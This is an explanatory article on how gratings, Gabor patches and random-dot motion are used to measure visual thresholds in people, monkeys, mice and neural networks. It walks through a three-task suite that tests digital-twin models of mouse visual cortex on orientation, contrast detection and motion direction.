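# Testing visual models with gratings, contrast targets and random-dot motion

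## Gratings, Gabor patches and moving dots as tests of a visual system

Gratings, Gabor patches and random-dot kinematograms are synthetic stimuli that vision scientists use to measure what an observer can see. A grating is a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes. A Gabor patch is a small piece of grating that fades into its background, and a random-dot kinematogram is a film of dots in which a set fraction moves in one direction while the rest move at random. A few numbers define each stimulus, so the experimenter can change one property, such as the faintness of the stripes, and record how the observer's answers change. This kind of measurement, called psychophysics, was first done with people and later also with monkeys and mice.

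Researchers now present the same stimuli to artificial visual models, mostly deep neural networks. Some of these networks were trained to label photographs, while others, called digital twins, were trained to predict how recorded neurons respond to visual input. Researchers usually evaluate a digital twin by its neural prediction score, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to stimuli held out of training. Tests with gratings and dots instead measure whether the model's internal activity carries enough information to distinguish one tilt from another, a faint pattern from a blank, or leftward from rightward motion.

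### The stimuli

Brightness in a grating follows a sine wave in one direction and stays constant along the stripes. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, a study of digital twins of the mouse visual cortex, drew their gratings with this formula:

I(x, y) = μ + (c/2) · sin(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ) + φ)

I is the brightness at the pixel (x, y), on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and μ is the mean brightness, here 0.5. The angle θ sets the orientation by giving the direction in which brightness changes, so the stripes run at right angles to it and are vertical when θ is 0. Orientations repeat after 180 degrees. Spatial frequency, f, is the number of light-dark cycles per unit of distance. At 0.10 cycles per pixel, one cycle spans ten pixels and eight cycles fit across an image 80 pixels wide. The phase φ shifts the stripes sideways.

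Contrast, c, sets how far the brightness swings around its mean. It equals the difference between the brightest and darkest points divided by twice the mean, which is the common definition of contrast. At c = 1 the stripes range from black (0) to white (1), while at c = 0.02 they range from 0.49 to 0.51 and the image is close to uniform grey.

Researchers who study human and animal vision usually give spatial frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle, because the angle a pattern takes up at the eye matters more than its size on a screen. A thumb at arm's length spans about two degrees. Lima and colleagues mapped a visual field 120 degrees wide onto their 80 pixels, so each pixel covers 1.5 degrees and 0.10 cycles per pixel is about 0.07 cycles per degree. That is very coarse by human standards, but mice have coarse vision.

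Multiplying the sine term by a bell-shaped window turns the grating into a Gabor patch:

I(x, y) = μ + (c/2) · exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²) · sin(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ) + φ)

Here x and y are measured from the centre of the patch, and σ is the width of the window. At 2σ from the centre, the stripes have about 14% of their full contrast, and a little further out they fade into the grey. A Gabor patch has a location as well as an orientation and a spatial frequency, so it suits detection tasks. It also resembles the patterns that most strongly activate many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision.

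Testing motion perception requires a different stimulus, because an observer can work out an object's direction by comparing its earlier and current positions, without sensing motion. Random dots prevent this. In *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992) showed monkeys a rapid stream of small bright dots plotted by a computer. Some were signal dots, which the computer plotted again 45 milliseconds later, a small fixed step away. The size of the step set the speed. All other dots appeared at random positions. The fraction of signal dots is the coherence, which Britten and colleagues call "correlation". At 0% coherence, the display contains motion equally in every direction, and at 100%, the whole field moves rigidly together.

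Each frame of the film is a random scatter of dots, whatever the coherence or direction, so an observer can detect the direction only by comparing frames. Following a single dot helps little, because in this version the coherence is also the probability that a dot makes another coordinated step. At 10% coherence, one dot in ten makes such a step and one in a hundred makes two in a row. An observer therefore has to combine many brief local movements across space and time.

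Other versions achieve this by giving each dot a fixed lifetime, after which it disappears and a new one starts somewhere else. In *Pupil-linked arousal is driven by decision uncertainty and alters serial choice bias*, the signal dots lasted four frames. *Visual Short-Term Memory for Coherent and Sequential Motion* describes a lifetime of 47 milliseconds, chosen to stop viewers from tracking individual dots. Lima and colleagues used a lifetime of 20 frames in an 80-frame film. Lifetime matters when comparing such tests, because viewers can gain more from following single dots when the dots last longer.

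### From answers to thresholds

Two procedures supply most of the data. Prins and Kingdom (2018), in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research*, distinguish them by what a trial contains. In a yes/no task, each trial presents one stimulus, and the observer reports whether it contains the target. In a two-alternative forced choice task, each trial presents two stimuli, and the observer picks the one that contains the target. Guessing then gives 50% correct, or 1/m with m alternatives. Researchers also use "two-alternative forced choice" more loosely for a single stimulus with two permitted answers, such as a film of dots that move either left or right.

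Plotting performance against stimulus strength gives the psychometric function. Prins and Kingdom write it as

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · F(x; α, β)

where x is the strength of the stimulus and F is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The guess rate γ is the floor, 0.5 in a two-alternative task. The lapse rate λ allows for errors that have nothing to do with the stimulus, such as a slip of the hand. The parameter α places the curve along the horizontal axis, and β sets its steepness.

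Britten and colleagues fitted a member of this family to their monkeys' answers, with no lapses:

p = 1 − 0.5 · exp(−(c/α)^β)

In this formula, p is the proportion correct and c is the coherence. When c equals α, the exponential is exp(−1) = 0.368, and p is 1 − 0.368/2, or about 82%. The threshold α is therefore the coherence at which the monkey gets about 82% of trials right. In one session, the fit gave α = 6.1% and β = 1.17. The fitted curve predicts 68% correct at half the threshold coherence and 95% at twice the threshold.

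The 82% level is a convention, and other studies use other levels. *A neural geometry approach comprehensively explains apparently conflicting models of visual perceptual learning*, which tested a neural network, used accuracies of 55% and 70%. Readers therefore need to know which level each study used before comparing thresholds from two studies.

Sensitivity is the inverse of the threshold, so an observer who needs a contrast of 0.01 to detect a pattern has a sensitivity of 100. Measuring it at a series of spatial frequencies gives the contrast sensitivity function (CSF), which in people peaks at a few cycles per degree and falls off for coarser and finer stripes. *The Contrast Sensitivity Function* (Hou, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the curve as the boundary between visible and invisible patterns, and notes that it combines every limit from the optics of the eye to the neurons of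 the cortex. A network has no eye unless someone simulates one, so a human-like curve in a network would need another explanation.

Yes/no tasks have a complication, because the proportion of "yes" answers depends on the observer's willingness to say yes. Signal detection theory separates that willingness from sensitivity. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* summarises the idea. Each trial gives the observer a noisy amount of evidence, and the observer answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence with the target and without it, in units of the noise's standard deviation. Two observed rates suffice to calculate it:

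d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit is a "yes" when the target is present, a false alarm is a "yes" when it is absent, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. An observer with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. Another observer, with 95% hits and 48% false alarms, has a d′ of 1.645 − (−0.050), or about 1.70. The two are practically equal in sensitivity, but the second says yes more readily.

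A hit rate of 100% would make d′ infinite, so Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*, added 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials, and did the same for false alarms. A hundred hits in a hundred trials then give a hit rate of 99.5%, which has a z-score of 2.58. Reith and Wandell defined threshold as the contrast at which d′ reaches 1.5.

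### Where the noise comes from

All of these measures require noise. Without any noise, a faint grating of known phase differs from a blank field by the same amount on every trial. An observer with a well-placed criterion can therefore tell them apart every time, at any contrast above zero, until the computer's rounding erases the grating. If the criterion is too high, the observer misses the same grating every time. The psychometric function becomes a step whose position depends on the decision rule or the number format.

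For people and animals, noise is unavoidable. Light arrives as a random number of photons, and neurons respond differently to repeated identical stimuli. Britten and colleagues had a way to tell outside noise from inside noise. For 56 of their 216 neurons, the computer replayed exactly the same dot pattern on every trial with a given motion signal. The thresholds of neurons and monkeys did not change, which suggests that the variability limiting performance arose inside the animal. A network with fixed weights would react very differently to this procedure. The same film would produce the same output each time, and at each coherence the network would be always right or always wrong. (Language models are a partial exception, since they usually pick their words with some randomness.)

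The experimenter therefore has to supply the noise, and most add it to the image. Reith and Wandell simulated a camera sensor that catches about 300 photons per pixel. Photon counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, in this case about 17 photons. A grating of 1% contrast changes the expected count at a pixel by 3 photons at most, so the network can't reliably detect the grating from a single pixel and has to pool over many. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* describes random background noise as a key ingredient of its Gabor images. The noise was set to 0.25 for detecting contrast and 0.0625 for discriminating contrasts. Random-dot films already contain noise, because some of the dots move at random.

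Nuisance variables such as phase have a similar effect. If the phase of a grating changes from trial to trial, two gratings of the same orientation can differ at nearly every pixel, and a simple classifier has to rely on features they share.

Researchers can also add noise inside the network. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) examines networks that recognise handwritten digits, and varies the layer and the stage of the artificial neurons' computation at which noise is added. This noise is closer to the variability of real neurons, but researchers still have to choose how much to add.

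A network's threshold therefore depends on both the network and the noise. *A neural geometry approach* reports 1,000 trials at each combination of ten contrasts and eight noise levels, and derives a separate threshold for each noise level. Saying that a network detects gratings at 2% contrast would mean little without the noise level. It is more informative to compare networks on identical noisy images, examine the shape of one network's CSF, or compare a network with an ideal observer, which is a calculation of the best performance that the signal and the noise allow.

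### Neurons, people and machines on a common scale

Thresholds can be used to compare very different systems. Newsome, Britten and Movshon (1989), in *Neuronal correlates of a perceptual decision*, first reported experiments that used them this way, and Britten and colleagues published the full account three years later. They recorded from single neurons in MT, an area of the monkey's cortex where most cells respond selectively to the direction of motion. For each neuron, they matched the dot film to the part of the visual field that the cell covered and to the speed and direction that it responded to most strongly. The monkey watched the same film for two seconds, then looked at one of two lights to report the direction, and received a drop of water or juice if it was right.

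A rule converts a neuron's spike counts into a judgement of direction. It compares the counts from two trials, one with motion in the neuron's preferred direction and one with motion in the opposite direction, and takes the larger as the sign of preferred motion. The two distributions of counts determine the probability that this choice is correct. For one neuron, the probability was 51% at 0.8% coherence and 99% at 12.8%. The neuron's threshold was 4.4% coherence, compared with 6.1% for the monkey in the same session.

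Earlier studies had found most cortical neurons much less sensitive than the whole animal, but they typically compared data from different times, conditions and even species. Across the 216 MT neurons, the ratio of the neuron's threshold to the monkey's had a geometric mean of 1.19. For 109 of them, the neuron's and the monkey's psychometric functions did not differ significantly. Individual pairs varied widely. One neuron's threshold was 4.7% when the monkey's was 13.0%, and another's was 27.0% when the monkey's was 3.1%. Across neurons, the two thresholds correlated only weakly (r = 0.29).

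Britten and colleagues had to tailor the task to each cell, because the same neurons would have looked poor with dots in the wrong place or moving at the wrong speed. The spikes of the 4.7% neuron contained information that the monkey evidently did not fully use. In networks, as in monkeys, an experimenter can extract information that the system itself does not act on.

ModelFest began in 1996 as a yearly symposium of the Optical Society of America where researchers demonstrated their models of early human vision. The group then decided to build a public data set on human pattern detection, to calibrate and test models on a common scale. The data set had to be varied enough to distinguish between models and small enough that many laboratories would volunteer to measure it. The group chose 44 patterns, each about two by two degrees.

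The ModelFest stimulus list starts with ten Gabor patches of equal size, from 1.12 to 30 cycles per degree. A finer pattern of the same size also contains more stripes, so the next four patches shrink as their frequency rises, which lets a modeller separate the effect of frequency from that of the number of stripes. Seven stretched Gabor patches and four mixtures of two frequencies follow. The rest include blobs, an edge, a line, a checkerboard, noise and a photograph of San Francisco. The ModelFest baseline data contain 2,752 thresholds, four from each of 16 observers for 43 of the stimuli. Watson and Ahumada (2005), in *A standard model for foveal detection of spatial contrast*, fitted a range of simple models to these data, combining a contrast sensitivity function with components such as separate channels for different spatial frequencies. Because all the models were fitted to the same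 thresholds, differences in fit reflected the models and not the choice of stimuli. The patterns are still used, and the software library stimupy can redraw them all.

Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2013), in *The Neural Representation Benchmark and its Evaluation on Brain and Machine*, extended the common scale to brains and machines. Instead of gratings, they used images of cars, faces, fruits and four other categories of object on random backgrounds, with low, medium or high variation in position, size and pose. The neural recordings came from 128 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, an intermediate and a late stage of the monkey's object-recognition system. They scored the neural responses and the features of computer models with the same analysis. For each representation, they found the main dimensions along which it varies across the images, fitted a linear classifier to the first few, and tracked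 how accuracy grew as they added more. A representation scores well if the classifier needs only a few dimensions to be accurate.

| Representation | Low variation | Medium variation | High variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT recordings | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| V4 recordings | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Gabor filters imitating V1 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Krizhevsky network of 2012 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

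The bottom row is the deep network now usually called AlexNet, which set off the spread of deep learning in computer vision. It did better than the IT recordings on the hardest images. However, the recordings covered only a sample of IT, and the monkeys viewed each image passively for a tenth of a second. Cadieu and colleagues thought that their few hundred sites probably underestimated the performance of the whole area.

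They also explained why they scored each model on a task rather than on how well it predicts neural activity. Some details of neural activity may have nothing to do with the outside world, and reproducing them does not make a model a better representation. The drawback, which they acknowledged, is that somebody has to choose the task.

Their benchmark summarized each representation with one number per level of difficulty. In *PsyPhy*, RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) argued for keeping the whole curve of accuracy against the amount of change in an image. They blurred, rotated or otherwise altered images in small steps and plotted a network's accuracy at each step. The curve shows how much change makes recognition fail, as well as how often it fails.

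### Getting an answer out of a model

A monkey can look at a light and a person can press a key, but most visual models have no output for "tilted left" or "nothing there". Researchers get around this in four ways:

- With a trained readout, they keep the model's weights fixed, collect its internal activity (its frozen features) for many labelled stimuli, and fit a simple classifier to that activity, usually a linear one.
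- With feature distance, they train nothing and measure how far apart two stimuli, such as a Gabor patch and a blank, lie in the model's internal activity.
- With full training, they adjust all of a network's weights on the task itself, as Reith and Wandell did, and so measure what the network can learn.
- With a model that produces language, they put a question about the image and score the reply in words.

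*MindSet* (2024) is a toolbox for running psychological experiments on deep networks. Its methods include measuring feature similarity and using trained decoders. It can also score a network's existing object labels on unfamiliar kinds of images.

The neural prediction score needs none of this, because a digital twin outputs predicted neural activity. Lima and colleagues calculate the Pearson correlation between each neuron's predicted and recorded responses in stretches of 100 samples, then average over the stretches and over the neurons. A score of 1 would mean that the prediction rises and falls in exact proportion to the recording, and a score of 0 that the two have no linear relation. Even a perfect model of how the stimulus drives a neuron would score below 1, because the neuron's response to the same stimulus varies. Errors of overall scale don't lower the correlation, so a model that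 always predicts half the true firing rate can score as well as one that predicts the true rate.

For brain models, a more important limitation is that the score averages over everything in the held-out films, and orientation, contrast and motion all change together in the view of a running mouse. As Lima and colleagues stress, two models can reach the same correlation with different internal representations. The score does not show which visual properties either model makes available. A set of gratings in which the correct answer depends only on orientation can show whether a model makes orientation available.

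## A three-task suite for models of mouse visual cortex: how it is built

Lima and colleagues built a suite of three tests, one each for the orientation of a grating, the presence of a faint Gabor patch, and the direction of moving dots. They ran it on eight digital twins of mouse V1 that had the same training data and objective and differed only in the component that processes single images. A consistent difference between two twins on a test therefore points to that component.

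### Eight twins of the same neurons

The recordings come from *Joint coding of visual input and eye/head position in V1* (Parker, Abe and colleagues, 2022), in which mice moved freely around an arena. Each mouse had a 128-channel silicon probe implanted in its V1 and two miniature cameras mounted on its head. One camera filmed about 120 degrees of the scene in front of the mouse, and the other filmed its right eye. The arena contained black and white blocks, walls covered with white noise and oriented gratings, and a monitor showing moving spots.

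None of the twins was trained on the three tasks, but their training films contained gratings and moving spots because of this arena. If a twin's features separate orientations well, the wallpaper may be part of the reason. Twins trained on recordings from mice in a more natural setting might have different features.

Xu, Hou and colleagues built the parent model in *Multimodal Deep Learning Model Unveils Behavioral Dynamics of V1 Activity in Freely Moving Mice* (2023). They used about an hour of recording from each of three mice, shrank the film to 60 by 80 pixels, and resampled everything to one frame per 48 milliseconds. They removed neurons that fired fewer than three times a second, which left 68, 32 and 49 neurons. Lima and colleagues used the same frame size and timing and also trained on three mice, but they kept every recorded neuron.

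Each twin has three stages. An image encoder turns one greyscale frame, which has 4,800 pixels, into 108 numbers. It processes every frame separately and keeps no memory of earlier ones. Memory enters at the second stage, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is a layer of 512 hidden units that the network updates after each frame:

h(t) = (1 − u(t)) · h(t−1) + u(t) · g(t)

Here h is the layer's state, a list of 512 numbers. The proposed new state g and the value u both depend on the latest frame and the previous state. For each unit, u lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the unit moves towards its proposed value. After five frames, the third stage takes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each recorded neuron and passes it through a function that keeps the result positive, to predict the neuron's activity in the next 48 milliseconds. The mice share one encoder and one GRU, but each mouse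 has its own output stage because each has different neurons.

For a neuron with recorded activity y and predicted activity ŷ, training minimises the loss ŷ − y · log ŷ, which is smallest when the two are equal. If the neuron fired twice, the loss is 0.61 for a prediction of 2, 1.00 for a prediction of 1 and 1.23 for a prediction of 4. A small penalty keeps the weights of the output stage low. Representing orientation, contrast or motion lowers the loss only if it helps to predict the neurons' activity.

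One of the eight encoders is Xu and colleagues' small network, which has three convolutional layers (these apply the same small filters at every position in the image). The other seven are compact networks from computer vision: ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNet-V2, AlexNet, SqueezeNet, ShuffleNet-V2 and RegNet. Lima and colleagues changed their first layers to accept greyscale images and their last layers to output 108 numbers. Xu and colleagues had already compared their encoder with two of these networks, without a recurrent layer, and theirs best predicted the recordings from all three mice. For the first mouse, its predictions had a correlation of 0.596 with the smoothed recordings, against 0.517 for ResNet-18 and 0.542 for EfficientNet-B0. Lima and colleagues trained each of the eight versions three times from different random seeds, for a total of 24 trained networks.

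The twins receive only the film. The full model of Xu and colleagues also received the animal's running speed, pupil size, and eye and head position, which raised its correlation for the first mouse to 0.646. Parker and colleagues found that a quarter of their neurons changed their firing rate at least twofold with eye or head position. Some of the activity the twins have to predict therefore depends on things the film shows only indirectly, and this lowers the neural prediction score of every encoder in the suite.

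### From a frozen twin to an answer

All three tasks use a linear readout trained on the twin's frozen features. Lima and colleagues generate separate synthetic stimuli for training, validation and testing. Within each training run, all eight encoders receive the same stimuli, so none gets an easier set.

With two answers, the readout multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and chooses by the sign of the total. With eight answers, it computes eight such totals and picks the largest. The orientation readout therefore has 872 adjustable numbers and the other two have 513 each, far fewer than the twin has.

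The orientation task uses the 108 outputs of the twin's encoder for a single image, so its score does not involve the GRU. The other two tasks involve time and use the GRU's 512 hidden units. None of the readouts uses the twin's predictions for the recorded neurons. A readout can therefore rely on a combination of hidden units that has almost no weight in any neuron's prediction, so a good task score does not imply that the predicted neurons carry the same information.

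### Sorting gratings into eight orientations

In the orientation task, each image is a grating that fills the whole frame. The readout assigns it to one of eight orientation classes, so chance accuracy is 12.5%. The classes divide 180 degrees into bins of 22.5 degrees, and orientation varies continuously within each bin.

Sorting continuously varying angles into classes is harder than naming eight fixed angles. Gratings at 22 and 23 degrees belong to different classes, even though gratings at 1 and 22 degrees belong to the same one. An observer whose estimates of angle had normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 degrees would score about 82%, and nearly all its mistakes would be on gratings close to a boundary.

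Phase varies freely over the full cycle. The other nuisance variables take a few fixed values, and a second test set shifts them:

| Nuisance variable | Training and first test set | Shifted test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial frequency (cycles per pixel) | 0.02, 0.06, 0.10, 0.14, 0.18 | 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16, 0.20 |
| Contrast | 0.70, 0.85, 1.00 | 0.55, 0.75, 0.95 |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 0.00, 0.04, 0.08 | 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 |
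| Blur (width in pixels) | 0.00, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.45, 0.60, 0.80, 1.00 |
| Mean brightness | 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.50, 0.54 |

Lima and colleagues call the second set "out-of-distribution" and use accuracy on it for their comparison with neural prediction. The shift is mild, because four of the five new spatial frequencies lie between the readout's training frequencies and the fifth is only slightly finer than the finest of them. The set mainly penalises a readout that has learned to recognise gratings only at the five training frequencies. It contains no faint gratings, plaids or natural textures.

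Errors come mostly from what the encoder discards or mixes together, not from noise. At the lowest contrast in the table, 0.55, the stripes swing 0.275 above and below the mean, while the strongest noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 at each pixel. An observer that pools 4,800 pixels would easily detect such a grating.

The number of training examples rises in nine steps from 25 to 20,000. With 25 examples, the readout trains on about three gratings per class, so it succeeds only if the features already group gratings by orientation regardless of phase and frequency. With 20,000, it has enough data to learn a more complicated combination of features. The main score is the accuracy at 20,000 training examples, measured on 10,000 test images. The area under the learning curve is a secondary measure. With that many test images, random sampling of the test set shifts the accuracy by about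 half a percentage point.

Lima and colleagues do not name an animal experiment as the model for this task, but mice can do a simpler version of it. In *Contrast-dependent orientation discrimination in the mouse*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2015) trained mice to distinguish between two gratings at right angles to each other. The mice tended to perform better at higher contrast, and a measure of how well V1 neurons separated the two orientations also tended to increase.

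### Why random phase rules out a linear shortcut

If a linear readout could do the task on the raw pixels, it would not need the encoder, so its accuracy would not measure what the encoder contributes. Random phase prevents this, as a two-class version of the task shows.

Suppose a linear rule is applied to noiseless gratings of random phase, half of them vertical and half horizontal. The rule multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and classifies the grating as vertical if the total is zero or more. The total is k + r, where k comes from the constant and the uniform grey background and is the same for every image, and r comes from the stripes. Shifting the grating by half a cycle swaps its light and dark stripes, which changes r to −r and leaves k unchanged. Each grating therefore has a partner of the same orientation whose total is k − r.

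Suppose k is zero or positive. The rule gets a horizontal grating right only when the total is negative. The totals for each horizontal pair, k + r and k − r, add up to 2k, so they cannot both be negative. The rule therefore gets at most half of the horizontal gratings right. Even if it gets all of the vertical ones right, its overall accuracy is 75%. If k is negative, the same argument applies with the orientations swapped.

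Some rules do reach 75%. In one such rule, the weights form a horizontal grating and k is zero. Every vertical grating then gives a total of exactly zero, which the rule correctly classifies as "vertical". Horizontal gratings give positive and negative totals equally often, so the rule gets half of them right.

The same argument applies to the actual task, which has eight classes. A readout with eight totals can classify both members of a pair correctly only if the pair belongs to the class whose total has the largest constant part. One class can therefore reach 100% and the other seven at most 50%, so overall accuracy cannot exceed 4.5/8, or about 56%. Blur, changes of contrast or brightness, and noise that is equally often positive and negative do not change this limit. Five of the eight encoders exceed it on the shifted test set, so their features cannot all be weighted sums of pixels.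 A score below 56% does not show that an encoder's features are weighted sums of pixels, because a highly nonlinear encoder can still discard orientation.

The missing ingredient can be very simple. Take two filters, both vertical gratings of 0.10 cycles per pixel, with one a quarter of a cycle ahead of the other. Multiply an image by each filter pixel by pixel and add up the products. For a vertical grating of full contrast and the same frequency, on an image of 60 by 80 pixels, the results are:

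| Phase of the grating | First filter | Second filter | Sum of the two squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1,200 | 0 | 1,440,000 |
| 60° | 600 | 1,039 | 1,440,000 |
| 90° | 0 | 1,200 | 1,440,000 |
| 180° | −1,200 | 0 | 1,440,000 |

Each filter's output changes in size and sign with phase, but the sum of the two squared outputs stays constant because cos² φ + sin² φ = 1. A horizontal grating gives zero for both filters at every phase, since its brightness is constant along each row while the filters complete eight full cycles. Any cut-off between 0 and 1,440,000 therefore separates the two orientations perfectly.

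Exact squaring isn't necessary, because the artificial neurons in the encoder of Xu and colleagues set negative values to zero, and four of them with filters a quarter of a cycle apart give nearly the same result. Their outputs add up to between 1,200 and 1,697 for a vertical grating, depending on phase, and to zero for a horizontal grating. A linear readout can add the outputs, but the encoder has to set the negative values to zero first.

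The visual cortex contains cells of both kinds. The responses of "simple" cells in V1 depend on the position of an edge and on which side of it is bright, like those of the single filters above. "Complex" cells respond to the edge regardless of either, like the sum of squares (Yunzab, Cloherty and Ibbotson, 2019, *Comparison of contrast-dependent phase sensitivity in primary visual cortex*). *Synaptic Basis for Contrast-Dependent Shifts in Functional Identity in Mouse V1* (Yunzab, Choi and colleagues, 2019) describes the change from simple to complex responses as a central transformation in the mammalian visual cortex. It also notes that some complex cells behave like simple cells when the stimulus is weak. The orientation task uses high-contrast gratings, for which the difference between the two kinds of cell is clearest.

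### Detecting a flashed Gabor patch

The contrast task presents five-frame clips, which last 240 milliseconds if each frame stands for 48 milliseconds, as in training. Each clip shows a noisy background, either alone or with a Gabor patch that appears in one of the last three frames, always in the same place. The readout receives the GRU's state after the fifth frame, so the GRU has to retain a trace of the patch for up to two further frames.

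Lima and colleagues train the readout on nine contrasts from 0.05 to 1.0 and test it on 16 levels from 0 to 1.0. At two of the test levels, 0.02 and 0.04, the patch is fainter than any in training. A single readout covers all levels, so the criterion for a "yes" response is the same at every contrast.

The features needed for detection differ from those needed for the orientation task. During training, the background noise, spatial frequency and blur vary, but Lima and colleagues do not list phase among the properties that change. If the phase is fixed, the light and dark parts of the patch always fall in the same places, so a template on the raw pixels could detect it without squaring. The task would then be difficult because of the noise and the need for memory.

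The contrast-detection task is based on an experiment by Glickfeld, Histed and Maunsell (2013), reported in *Mouse primary visual cortex is used to detect both orientation and contrast changes*. Their mice learned to report a change in the contrast or orientation of a stimulus. The experimenters could briefly suppress V1 by using light to activate its inhibitory neurons. Suppression that raised neurons' contrast thresholds by a median of only 14% was accompanied by a doubling of the animals' own threshold, and the effect depended on where in the visual field the stimulus appeared. Mice therefore depend on V1 to detect contrast, which makes contrast detection a reasonable task for a model of V1.

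Goldbach, Akitake and colleagues describe the procedure for a later version of the experiment in *Performance in even a simple perceptual task depends on mouse secondary visual areas*. A mouse with its head held still faces a grey screen. After a random delay, a Gabor patch about 14 degrees wide appears, and the mouse has to release a lever to earn a drop of liquid. The model's version is easier in that the readout judges a clip of fixed length and cannot respond too early, but the noisy background makes it harder.

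Goldbach and colleagues also provide the best argument for using a linear readout here, as well as a reason for caution. V1 neurons fire more as contrast rises, so a weighted sum of their activity should be enough to detect the patch without further visual processing. However, when the experimenters silenced the areas that receive V1's output, the mice got worse at the task. A linear readout measures what information is available in a V1-like representation, but the mouse evidently relies on further processing to do the task.

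At each contrast c, the score is the balanced accuracy:

BA(c) = ½ · (hit rate at c + correct-rejection rate)

The correct-rejection rate is the proportion of blank clips for which the readout outputs "no". At zero contrast the "target" clips are blank too, so the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate and BA is 0.5 whatever the criterion.

Above zero contrast, the criterion does affect the score. The two observers described earlier, one with 80% hits and 20% false alarms and the other with 95% and 48%, have nearly the same sensitivity (d′ of about 1.7) but balanced accuracies of 0.80 and 0.735. False alarms on the blank clips also limit the score at every contrast. A readout with 20% false alarms cannot exceed 0.90, even if it never misses a patch. Twins whose features contain the same information can therefore differ in balanced accuracy because their readouts have different criteria.

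### Telling two directions of motion apart

In the motion task, the readout decides between two directions of motion in random-dot films of 80 frames, which last 3.84 seconds at 48 milliseconds per frame. Lima and colleagues train it at five coherences from 0.63 to 0.95 and test it at 13 levels from 0 to 0.95. Below 0.63, the readout must therefore apply what it learned from clear motion to noisier films. They also rescale each feature to a common mean and spread, because the readouts did not reliably settle on a solution otherwise.

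Because the encoder processes each frame separately, the GRU has to work out the direction of motion by comparing the 108 numbers for one frame with what it retains of earlier frames. This comparison has to be nonlinear, because each frame on its own has the same statistics for both directions, so the average of any weighted sum over the film is the same for both. One suitable nonlinear comparison is a product that is large when a dot in one frame has a neighbour on the correct side in the next. The GRU can form such products because its update multiplies the old state by a quantity that depends on the new frame.

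The comparison can succeed only if the encoder preserves small changes of position. AlexNet and the encoder of Xu and colleagues pass a map of features at different positions to their final layers, while ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and the other four average each feature over the whole image just before the output or as the last step. This difference has little to do with the neurons. Averaging should help with the orientation task, where position and phase are irrelevant, and hurt with motion, where a shift of the dots leaves the averages nearly unchanged. The results do not follow this division neatly, since SqueezeNet has the highest motion score, so some information about position must survive the averaging.

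Lima and colleagues divide each film into 16 chunks of five frames, run the twin on each chunk, and give the readout only the GRU's state at the end of the last chunk. They do not specify whether the GRU starts each chunk from a blank state or from its state at the end of the previous chunk, so it is unclear how much of the film the readout can use.

If the GRU starts from a blank state, which would match the five-frame clips used in training, the first 75 frames have no influence. The readout would have to determine direction from the last 240 milliseconds, which contain four frame-to-frame steps. The dots' 20-frame lifetime would also do little to stop the GRU from following individual dots, because about four in five would survive all four steps if their lifetimes start at different moments. If the state carries over, the whole film can contribute, but the GRU then has to run for 80 frames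 after learning to predict neurons' responses from sequences of five. Low scores could therefore reflect too short a view of the film if the state starts blank, or a recurrent layer working outside its training conditions if the state carries over.

Five frames are enough for the twins' original purpose. When Xu and colleagues varied the number of film frames their model received from one to eight, the correlation with the recordings peaked at four frames for two of the mice and at six for the third, and the gains over a single frame were mostly small. Because a longer history improves the predictions so little, training a network to predict the recordings does little to encourage it to integrate motion over seconds.

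Lima and colleagues modelled this task on a touchscreen experiment that Stirman, Townsend and Smith published in 2016. Mice had to choose between two random-dot films whose directions differed by 90 degrees. After basic training, the mice learned this in 7 to 24 days, and on average they reached 70% correct at a coherence of 22%.

Other experiments give similar figures. *Perception of visual motion coherence by rats and mice* reports average thresholds of about 25%, two to three times those of people. Rats did best when the dots moved about 2 degrees between frames and each frame lasted less than a tenth of a second. On the twins' pixel grid, 2 degrees is just over one pixel, so the encoder has little room for error at the film's resolution. In *A Role for Mouse Primary Visual Cortex in Motion Perception*, trained mice chose the correct direction about 90% of the time when coherence was high,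 were still above chance at 16%, and improved when the film lasted longer. The readout's possible limit of 240 milliseconds is therefore a serious handicap in any comparison with animals.

### Reading an area under a curve

For the contrast and motion tasks, Lima and colleagues reduce each psychometric function to a single number, the normalised area under the curve. They plot accuracy against contrast or coherence and divide the area under the curve by the width of the range, which gives the average accuracy over the plotted range.

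Accuracy is 50% at zero coherence, and guessing gives 50% at every other coherence too, so the useful part of the scale starts at 0.5. An observer whose accuracy rises in a straight line from 50% at zero coherence to 100% at the highest coherence has an area of 0.75. With the coherences in this suite, an observer who is perfect at every coherence above zero has an area of about 0.98 rather than 1, because the line rises from 50% to 100% between the first two test levels.

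The mouse experiments allow a rough calibration. If an animal gets 50% correct at zero coherence, 70% at 0.22 and 90% at 0.95, with straight lines in between, the normalized area under its accuracy curve is (0.22 × 0.60 + 0.73 × 0.80) / 0.95, or about 0.75. That puts this hypothetical mouse halfway between guessing (0.5) and perfect performance (1), while a twin with an area of 0.55 is a tenth of the way.

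Very different curves can produce the same area. An observer who scores 55% at every coherence has an area of 0.55, and so does one who guesses up to a coherence of 0.76 and then improves linearly to 100% at 0.95. Only the second has a measurable threshold, which is a reason to look at the curves as well as the areas.

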